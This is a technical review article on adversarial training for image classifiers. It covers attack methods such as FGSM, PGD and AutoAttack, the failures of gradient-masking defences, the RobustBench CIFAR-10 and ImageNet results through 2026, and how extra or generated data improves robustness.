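# Adversarial training and the ceiling on robustness in image classifiers

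## What adversarial training is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Small, deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate network return the wrong label. Adversarial training generates such altered pictures while the network is learning and trains it to label them correctly. The idea goes back to 2013 and 2014 and is still the leading defence on the standard tests, but on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best networks of 2026 get about a quarter of the test images wrong under attack.

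### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x, written as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f return that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

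The last condition ensures the result is a valid image. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they used an approximate optimiser and found an adversarial example nearly indistinguishable from the original for every image they tried on every network they studied.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Adversarial examples also carried over between networks: images built to fool one small network caused 20.3% errors on a second, smaller one, while somewhat larger random noise caused none. Szegedy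 and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not just an accident of one network's training, an early hint that the data may contribute to them.

Later work mostly fixes the largest change an attacker may make instead, then looks for any change within that limit that fools the classifier. The set of permitted changes is the threat model, and the limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. The budget stands in for "too small to notice". *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) points out that this idea is hard to define in a usable way.

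Researchers usually measure the change to an image with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit on it restricts each value separately and allows all of them to change at once. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it restricts the overall change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or the whole image slightly.

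The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An image file stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, and under this budget an attacker can change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 of these numbers. The usual l2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which allows a change of a little over 2 per number if the attacker spreads it evenly.

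### How 3,072 tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs little more than multiplication. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Say it has 3,072 inputs and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each input by 8/255 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 8/255 where the weight is negative. Every one of these changes then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

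$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down. The pushes mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The aligned perturbation shifts the score 55 times as much as the random one, though both change each input by the same amount. An image with a score of 0.5 keeps its label under the random perturbation but changes label under the aligned one. With the budget per input fixed, the aligned shift also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so an attacker can change the score more on larger images.

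A deep network has no single list of weights that plays this role, but the gradient of the loss does a similar job. The loss L is a number that training is meant to reduce, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the image shows whether raising each input value would increase or decrease the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step, and named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It required little enough computation to use during training. On MNIST, training on such images cut a network's error rate under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

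The linear explanation accounts well for why aligned changes are more effective than random ones, but less well for the behavior of deep networks in general. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart than in random directions, the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

### The min-max objective

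The form of adversarial training in use today comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. They put an attacker inside the average, which for n training images gives:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

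For an image x with correct label y, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ in the permitted set S can cause. Here, S contains all changes within an l-infinity budget ε. The sum, divided by n, averages this worst-case loss over the training images, and the outer minimum is taken over the network's weights to make that average as small as possible. If the worst-case loss were near zero on new images too, no permitted attack could succeed on them, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

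The catch is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly either. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is FGSM in small repeated steps. It starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)$$

Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. For their CIFAR-10 network they used steps of α = 2 and a budget of ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose a red value was 120 in the original photograph and the random start moved it to 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the second step raises it to 129, which is 9 above the original, so the projection moves it back to 128. The other 3,071 values are updated by the same rule at the same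 time, and each new gradient is calculated from all the updated values.

After the last step comes an ordinary weight update, except that the network sees the attacked images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes it, for a batch of N images and a learning rate η, as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i^{*},\,y_i)$$

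where δ* is the change that PGD found. When the same photograph comes round again, the weights have moved and the attack starts afresh. A theorem by Danskin says that this update really does reduce the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues admit, but in their experiments the worst-case loss went down steadily anyway.

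Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and ordinary training needs one such pair per batch. With a ten-step attack, training needs ten pairs to build the attacked images and an eleventh to update the weights, which is about eleven times the computation. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold. Training on one-step attacks is faster, but Mądry and colleagues found that it fails at larger perturbation budgets. The network fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

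Their seven-step CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. It got 50.0% right under a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The two attacks had the same budget and differed only in the number of steps.

### TRADES and its dial

The objective above contains only attacked images, so it has no setting for how much accuracy on clean images to give up. Zhang and colleagues built one in. They split the robust error into two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change can push them over. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

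$$L(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network outputs, and B(x, ε) is the set of images within the budget. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the probabilities for the clean image and those for the worst attacked version of it, whether or not the network classified the clean image correctly. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ; later papers, including *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), use β.

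Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and the trade-off worsens as β grows. On CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, going from β = 0.1 to β = 1 raised accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%, about four points gained for each point lost. Raising β to 5 gave 50.6% and 81.7%, only about one point gained for each point lost. On MNIST, raising β barely lowered clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because telling digits apart is an easier task.

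The second term never uses the correct label, so TRADES can also learn from photographs that nobody has labelled.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. Any measured value is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack can only lower it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, since a single working attack is enough to break a defence.

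Gradient masking is the most common reason a network's measured robustness is too high. PGD uses the gradient to search for adversarial examples, so a network whose gradient is useless will look robust even if it has many adversarial examples. This can happen by accident, for example when a network gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network's clean accuracy was 81.3%, and a gradient attack on the usual loss only reduced it to 79.7%, but a broader set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's raw class scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, restored enough of the gradient for PGD to give a much more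 accurate estimate.

Other defences break the gradient by design. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on broken gradients. Some of these put the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient, so the attack ran the step normally but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. For defences that added randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network stayed at 47% under attack.

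They also listed signs that a robustness test has gone wrong. An attack that can change the picture without limit should always succeed, since it can swap in a different picture, so if it ever fails, the attack is faulty. Something is also wrong when a one-step attack beats one with many steps, or when random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed.

AutoAttack, the work of Croce and Hein, is an attempt to make decent testing routine. It is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other a variant of a loss that scaling cannot upset:

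$$-\,\frac{s_{\text{correct}}-s_{\text{rival}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}}$$

The s values are the raw class scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its best rival, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches randomly, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

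Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. It fell only modestly for plain adversarial training, from 47.0% to 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark in the field, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test.

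Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its scores should be read that way, because a fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence. Researchers therefore also use adaptive attacks, which they design for a particular defence. By 2020 the inventors of nearly all new defences were doing some adaptive testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only well-known tools. Often the inventors had reused an attack aimed at an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They also found that many defences that added a new trick to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

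Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a mathematical proof shows that no permitted change can alter the label, so it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, the certified accuracy was 93.32% and the accuracy measured with attacks was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two.

### How high, and why no higher

The remaining questions are how high robust accuracy can go and what causes the shortfall. The suspected causes are the data (which may contain patterns that predict the label but break under tiny changes), the representation that a network learns, the training method, and the way researchers define the attack.

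A "ceiling" on robustness can mean several things. A method has a ceiling if its results stop improving while another method could still do better on the same data. Mądry and colleagues reached 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but this was not the limit for the dataset, since TRADES reached 56.6% with the same network design under a similar twenty-step attack.

A dataset has a ceiling if no training method, whatever its loss function, can exceed a certain level of robustness with the available training images. Only more or different images can raise that level.

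A benchmark has a ceiling if the test itself makes a perfect score impossible for any classifier, however much data is available. Mądry and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an attacker may change every pixel value by more than half its range, which is enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey square. If images from all ten classes of CIFAR-10 become the same square, a classifier can be right about one class at most, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. A budget of 8/255 is much smaller, but some photographs are already ambiguous, and a small change may be enough to leave even a person unable to tell what they show.

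## What the benchmarks recorded from 2018 to 2026

RobustBench opened in 2020 as a public leaderboard for attack-resistant image classifiers. The field already had more than 2,000 papers, but it was still unclear which of their methods actually worked. Under the rules in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), anyone who enters a network must describe it in a public paper and normally has to share the trained weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack on it. If another attack later lowers the network's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower score as the "best known" robust accuracy and ranks the network by it.

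The leaderboard's organisers exclude networks whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, networks that make random choices, and networks that run their own optimisation for each image. Standard attacks often fail on these networks even when the networks are no more robust than others. Excluding them makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also limits the leaderboard to part of the field.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

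The table gives the main steps on CIFAR-10 as RobustBench listed them in April 2026. It starts with the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues (TRADES), followed by those of Carmon, Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang, Peng and Bartoldson, each with colleagues. The organisers ran AutoAttack on the older networks too, so the scores are comparable across years. They tested the TRADES network with a slightly smaller budget, 0.031 instead of 0.0314.

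| Network | Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 | 43.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 2019 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 | 31.8 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | yes | 89.69 | 59.53 | 30.2 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | yes | 91.10 | 65.87 | 25.2 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | yes | 92.23 | 66.56 | 25.7 |
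| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.6 |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 | 22.2 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 | 20.0 |

The gap between clean and robust accuracy fell from 43 percentage points to 20, because robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points while clean accuracy rose by less than 7. Of the 10,000 test images, the leading network classifies 7,371 correctly even under attack, another 1,997 correctly only without an attack, and the remaining 632 incorrectly even without one.

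A small gap does not by itself make a network good. One small network on the list, trained to make its robustness provable, has a gap of 12 points but classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

Progress was much faster at the beginning. The best score rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 59.53% by the end of 2019 and 65.87% by the end of 2020, or about 11 points a year. It then rose by 0.7 points in 2021 and not at all in 2022. The first networks trained on 50 million synthetic images added 4.5 points in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 2.6 in 2024, so the average gain from 2020 to 2024 was about 2 points a year. Points may be harder to gain at higher scores, but the share of remaining errors removed each year also fell, from about 22% between 2018 and 2020 to about 6% between 2020 and 2024.

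*VanillaBench* compared robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust networks were substantially less accurate on clean images. The gap on the leaderboard is small, with the ordinary network scoring 94.78% on clean images, only 1.1 points above the leader. But that ordinary network is a smaller design and was trained without synthetic images, so the gap is a poor measure of the accuracy lost to robust training.

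### Has anyone beaten 73.71%?

The CIFAR-10 table has had no new leader since 2024. This is weak evidence that research has stalled, because the leaderboard may be getting less attention. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed March 2025 as the date of the last change to RobustBench's code. Researchers still use the ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, lists Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10.

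At least one published result is higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, although one of its tables gives the robust figure as 74.94%. Every network in the table above is a WideResNet or a variant of one, a design that combines information from small neighbouring regions of an image. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. They trained it with TRADES on the 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had generated.

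They ran AutoAttack themselves and report no adaptive attack or outside test, and their network was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. But their method is standard adversarial training on a different network, with nothing added afterwards that might hide the gradient, so there is no particular reason to expect a large correction. A smaller problem is that they compared settings by accuracy on the test images, which favours whichever setting suits those images. The five values they tried for the weight β in TRADES gave robust accuracies between 70.69% and 71.31%, so choosing the best one can account for at most a few tenths of a point of their 1.26-point lead over Bartoldson and colleagues.

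### CIFAR-100, l2 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual budget is half as large, 4/255. The next table compares the leader in each setting with the best entry from 2020. The CIFAR-100 leader comes from RobustBench, and the l2 and ImageNet figures come from the list of downloadable networks that Croce and colleagues maintain.

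| Test and budget | Best entry of 2020: clean / robust (%) | Gap (points) | Leader: clean / robust (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 91.10 / 65.87 | 25.2 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 94.74 / 80.53 | 14.2 | 95.54 / 84.97 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 69.15 / 36.88 | 32.3 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 68.46 / 38.14 | 30.3 | 78.62 / 59.68 | 18.9 |

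On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 5.8 points and clean accuracy by 6.1, so the gap between them did not narrow. The gap on CIFAR-10 therefore narrowed partly because clean accuracy there was already above 90% and had little room to rise. The transformer of Wu and colleagues fits this pattern. They report 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a gap of 38 points, with both figures higher than the leader's.

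Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by more than 21 points, but nearly all of that gain had come by February 2023, when the top score reached 59.56%. The current leader, from a December 2023 preprint, scores 0.12 points higher. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures aren't directly comparable because their perturbation budgets differ by a factor of two.

The l2 leader has higher clean accuracy than the leaderboard's ordinary network, 95.54% against 94.78%. But it is also larger and was trained with extra data, so this doesn't show that l2 robustness can be gained without lowering clean accuracy.

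### MeanSparse

In June 2024 the MeanSparse paper claimed a new CIFAR-10 record of 72.08%. The method is added to a network that has already gone through adversarial training, at first Peng and colleagues' network, which had scored 71.07%. A later version, built on Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse works on the network's internal features, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and replaces any value close to a feature's average with the average itself. The paper argued that small variations around the average contribute little to accuracy but account for much of an attack's effect.

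Suppose a feature has an average of 2.0 and MeanSparse flattens everything within 0.3 of it. A photograph that produces 2.2 and an attacked copy that produces 2.25 now both give 2.0, so the small attack has no effect. But the output is constant everywhere between 1.7 and 2.3, so its gradient there is zero and provides no information to a gradient-following attack that pushing the feature past 2.3 would change the result. The network as a whole still has a gradient, so AutoAttack runs normally but becomes less effective.

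The remedy, which Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018, was a substitute gradient for the step that has none. With it, the two PGD variants in AutoAttack lowered the network's score from 75.28% to 73.10%. This was 0.6 points below the score of the network it started from, so the apparent gain of 1.6 points had come from a weak test.

The adapted attack also reduced the claimed record of June 2024 from 72.08% to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced a score of 44.78% to 42.25%, again slightly below the original network's score. These scores are all upper bounds on robustness, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but no gain from MeanSparse remains.

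An earlier and larger correction involved a method that added a block based on differential equations to the network of Rebuffi and colleagues. In 2021 the method scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have kept it in first place until 2024. Attack images made for the original network also worked on the new one and helped lower its score to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%.

Croce and colleagues had already met the problem in a network whose inventors claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that figure to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack's random search 30 times lowered it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

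Networks with plain adversarial training have held up much better. The CIFAR-100 leader's score, for example, fell only from 42.67% to 42.66% under a newer attack called MALT. The long rise in the CIFAR-10 table is therefore more believable than any single jump from a component added to a finished network.

### Differences that a ranking hides

The entries differed in how much training data they used. Gowal and colleagues entered two networks of the same design in 2020. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one also trained on extra images reached 65.87%. Among entries with neither extra nor synthetic images, the best score in April 2026 was 58.09%, only 5 points above TRADES. Most of the rise since 2019 therefore comes from networks trained on more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, but the leaderboard alone does not show how much of it is due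 to the added images and how much to larger networks and longer training.

Training time also matters. Wu and colleagues' large transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, or rounds of training, and about 75% after 10,000. That 2.8-point gain is larger than the gap between the leading model and Peng and colleagues' model.

Small differences between entries may also be chance. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy p of 73.71%, the standard error from the choice of images is

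$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10000}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7371\times0.2629}{10000}}\approx 0.0044$$

or 0.44 points. Comparisons between two networks are somewhat more precise than this, since both face the same images, but the 0.38 points between Wang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues are still too few to mean much. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gives a practical illustration. It used a fixed quarter of the test images and three of AutoAttack's four attacks to save computation, and its scores came out about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

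Researchers have also been using the same 10,000 images for years, and may have gradually fitted their methods to them. In 2021, Croce and colleagues checked for this using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images collected in a similar way. Networks with higher robust accuracy on the old images generally also had higher robust accuracy on the new ones, so the early progress was real. This check predates the three highest-scoring networks in the table.

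In the same study, the average over ten classes also hid wide differences in robust accuracy between classes. Robust accuracy was especially low for deer under l-infinity attacks.

All of these scores refer to one kind of change at one budget, and a network that scores well there can do badly under other conditions. Croce and colleagues report results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, with no attack. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average across the set of common image corruptions that includes fog. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under three norms, with several budgets for each, and reports failures that the standard test at 8/255 does not reveal.

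## Training experiments: what raises robust accuracy

Training experiments change one factor and hold the rest fixed, so they can separate causes that a leaderboard mixes together. On CIFAR-10, they suggest that researchers at first trained their networks for too long and on too few images.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues but tested the network throughout training, not just at the end. They trained it for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Soon after the first cut, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. From then on, its accuracy rose on attacked training images but fell on attacked test images, to 48.6% by the end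 of training. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

They named this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks also memorise their training images, but this rarely lowers their test accuracy. With adversarial training, robust test accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), by 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and by 22.8 on ImageNet, where it ended at 14.5%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the fall and made the best result worse.

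The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% under the twenty-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES, compared with the 56.6% they had reported for TRADES. TRADES had also relied on early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone matched virtually all the recent refinements of adversarial training. Results under AutoAttack support this, since RobustBench lists their network at 53.42% and TRADES at 53.08%, although their network is wider.

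Choosing the best epoch by looking at the test images inflates the score, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing it with 1,000 training images they had set aside. A smaller network then reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images.

Other standard cures for overfitting worked less well than early stopping on the same small network. Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image), mixup (which blends two images and their labels) and two kinds of penalty on large weights gave robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2% at the end of training. Combining these cures with early stopping added at most 0.4 points. Only training on half a million additional photographs clearly helped, raising the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%.

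### Photographs without labels

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, 2019) point out that the network of Mądry and colleagues classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only 46% of attacked test images. The network was therefore large enough to fit the attacked training images but did not generalize well to new ones. More training images are the natural remedy, and a theorem about a simplified task also suggests that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification.

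Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took extra training images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 also came from. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh class for everything else. After removing near-copies of test images, they kept the 50,000 images that this classifier assigned most confidently to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A second ordinary classifier, with 96.0% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, then labelled all 500,000. They trained a new network on both sets with TRADES, taking half of each batch from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images.

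A network of the same design, trained with early stopping but without the new images, reached 54.1% robust accuracy and 84.5% clean accuracy. Adding the images raised these figures to 62.5% and 89.7%, and robust accuracy no longer fell towards the end of training. Training used the usual number of weight updates for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, so a much longer run does not explain the gain, though each update used twice as many images as usual.

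The same photographs helped ordinary training far less, raising its clean accuracy by 0.4 points and leaving its robust accuracy at 0%. Extra images alone therefore don't defend a classifier, but they remove a shortage of images that mostly affects adversarial training.

Adding images raised robust accuracy much more than using their true labels instead of guessed ones. Carmon and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels on SVHN, which comes with an additional set of 531,000 labelled images. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with only the 73,000 core training images, 86.0% with the additional images and guessed labels, and 86.4% with true labels.

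Uesato and colleagues found that unlabelled images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost as much as labelled ones. A network trained on only 4,000 labelled images reached 32.5% under a twenty-step attack. Adding 32,000 more CIFAR-10 images raised this to 54.1% without their labels and to 55.5% with them. Even when the researchers deliberately mislabelled half of the added images, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

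They explain this by splitting the error, as TRADES does, into errors on clean images and errors caused by a small change to the image. Errors on clean images are already fairly rare, so most of the room for improvement is in the second kind. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" doesn't help the network tell cats from dogs, but it still trains the network to give the same answer for all images close to that photograph.

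The choice of images matters more than their labels. When Uesato and colleagues took their 32,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 5.5 points to 48.6%. Under a stronger attack, adding 200,000 web images to the full CIFAR-10 training set gave 53.4%, but adding 500,000 gave 49.0%, which they attribute to a larger share of irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues selected their images differently and did benefit from 500,000, though 100,000 gave about half of the gain.

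### Images from a generator

In 2021 researchers found that they could get most of this benefit without any new photographs. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and nothing else, then used it to make new ones. An ordinary classifier, also trained only on CIFAR-10, supplied the labels. Their training objective combines real and generated images:

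$$\min_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,g(\hat x))\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is an average, x̂ is a generated image, g(x̂) is the label the ordinary classifier gives it, and w is the weight on real images. Setting w = 1 gives plain adversarial training.

Their best generator was a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. With 100 million of its images, a large WideResNet reached 66.10% robust and 88.74% clean accuracy. In 2020, the same design had reached 57.14% robust and 85.29% clean accuracy without added images, and 65.87% and 91.10% with extra real photographs. The generated images therefore worked as well as the real ones for robust accuracy, but not for clean accuracy.

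This is puzzling at first, because the generator learned only from the 50,000 images that the classifier could already use. Even very poor images helped. For each class, Gowal and colleagues calculated the average of the 5,000 training images and how their pixel values vary together, then generated 100,000 random images with the same statistics, which look like coloured blurs. Training on 80% real images and 20% blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about the typical gain from TRADES or from averaging a network's weights. Any share of real images between 50% and 90% gave some gain.

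Their explanation is that extra images help only if they are varied and differ from those already in the training set. Cropping or flipping a photograph produces an image very close to the original, so the network learns little about the space between photographs. A generator fills in some of that space. It can do so without new data because its design includes assumptions about how images vary, and the classifier benefits from them. A network trained on 100 million different images also has less chance to memorise each one, which should reduce robust overfitting.

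Gowal and colleagues also worked out conditions under which training on generated images would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. For a network with no limit on its size, three conditions are enough:

- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the attacker's budget of a realistic one and fools the ordinary classifier.
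- Every realistic image has some chance of appearing among the generated ones.

Blurs can satisfy the last condition, since a random draw could in principle produce any picture. The condition is stricter for a network of limited size, because generated images must be as common in each part of image space as real ones. This is consistent with the finding that too many blurs lowered robust accuracy. No real generator or classifier meets these conditions exactly. The conditions explain how generated images could help, but the experiments do not establish that they help for this reason.

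Better generators brought further gains. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained the same network design on 20 million images from a newer diffusion model, instead of the earlier 100 million. RobustBench lists their network at 67.31% robust accuracy, compared with 63.38% for the earlier one, and its clean accuracy was almost 5 points higher. The number of generated images can't account for the improvement, but the leaderboard doesn't list training time, so some of the gain may come from a longer run.

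### Larger networks and steadier weights

A WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and found that wider ones reached higher robust accuracy at their best epoch, though all of them overfitted afterwards.

The table below pairs RobustBench entries that differ mainly in one respect. The network size and weight averaging comparisons each come from a single paper. Each of the other pairs comes from two papers, so the training settings may also differ in other ways.

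| Change | Held fixed | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, 34-10 to 70-16 | no added images | 56.26 to 57.61 | 1.35 |
| Larger network, 28-10 to 70-16 | extra real images | 62.76 to 65.87 | 3.11 |
| Larger network, 28-10 to 70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 63.38 to 66.10 | 2.72 |
| Weight averaging | modified WideResNet-34, extra real images | 61.56 to 62.54 | 0.98 |
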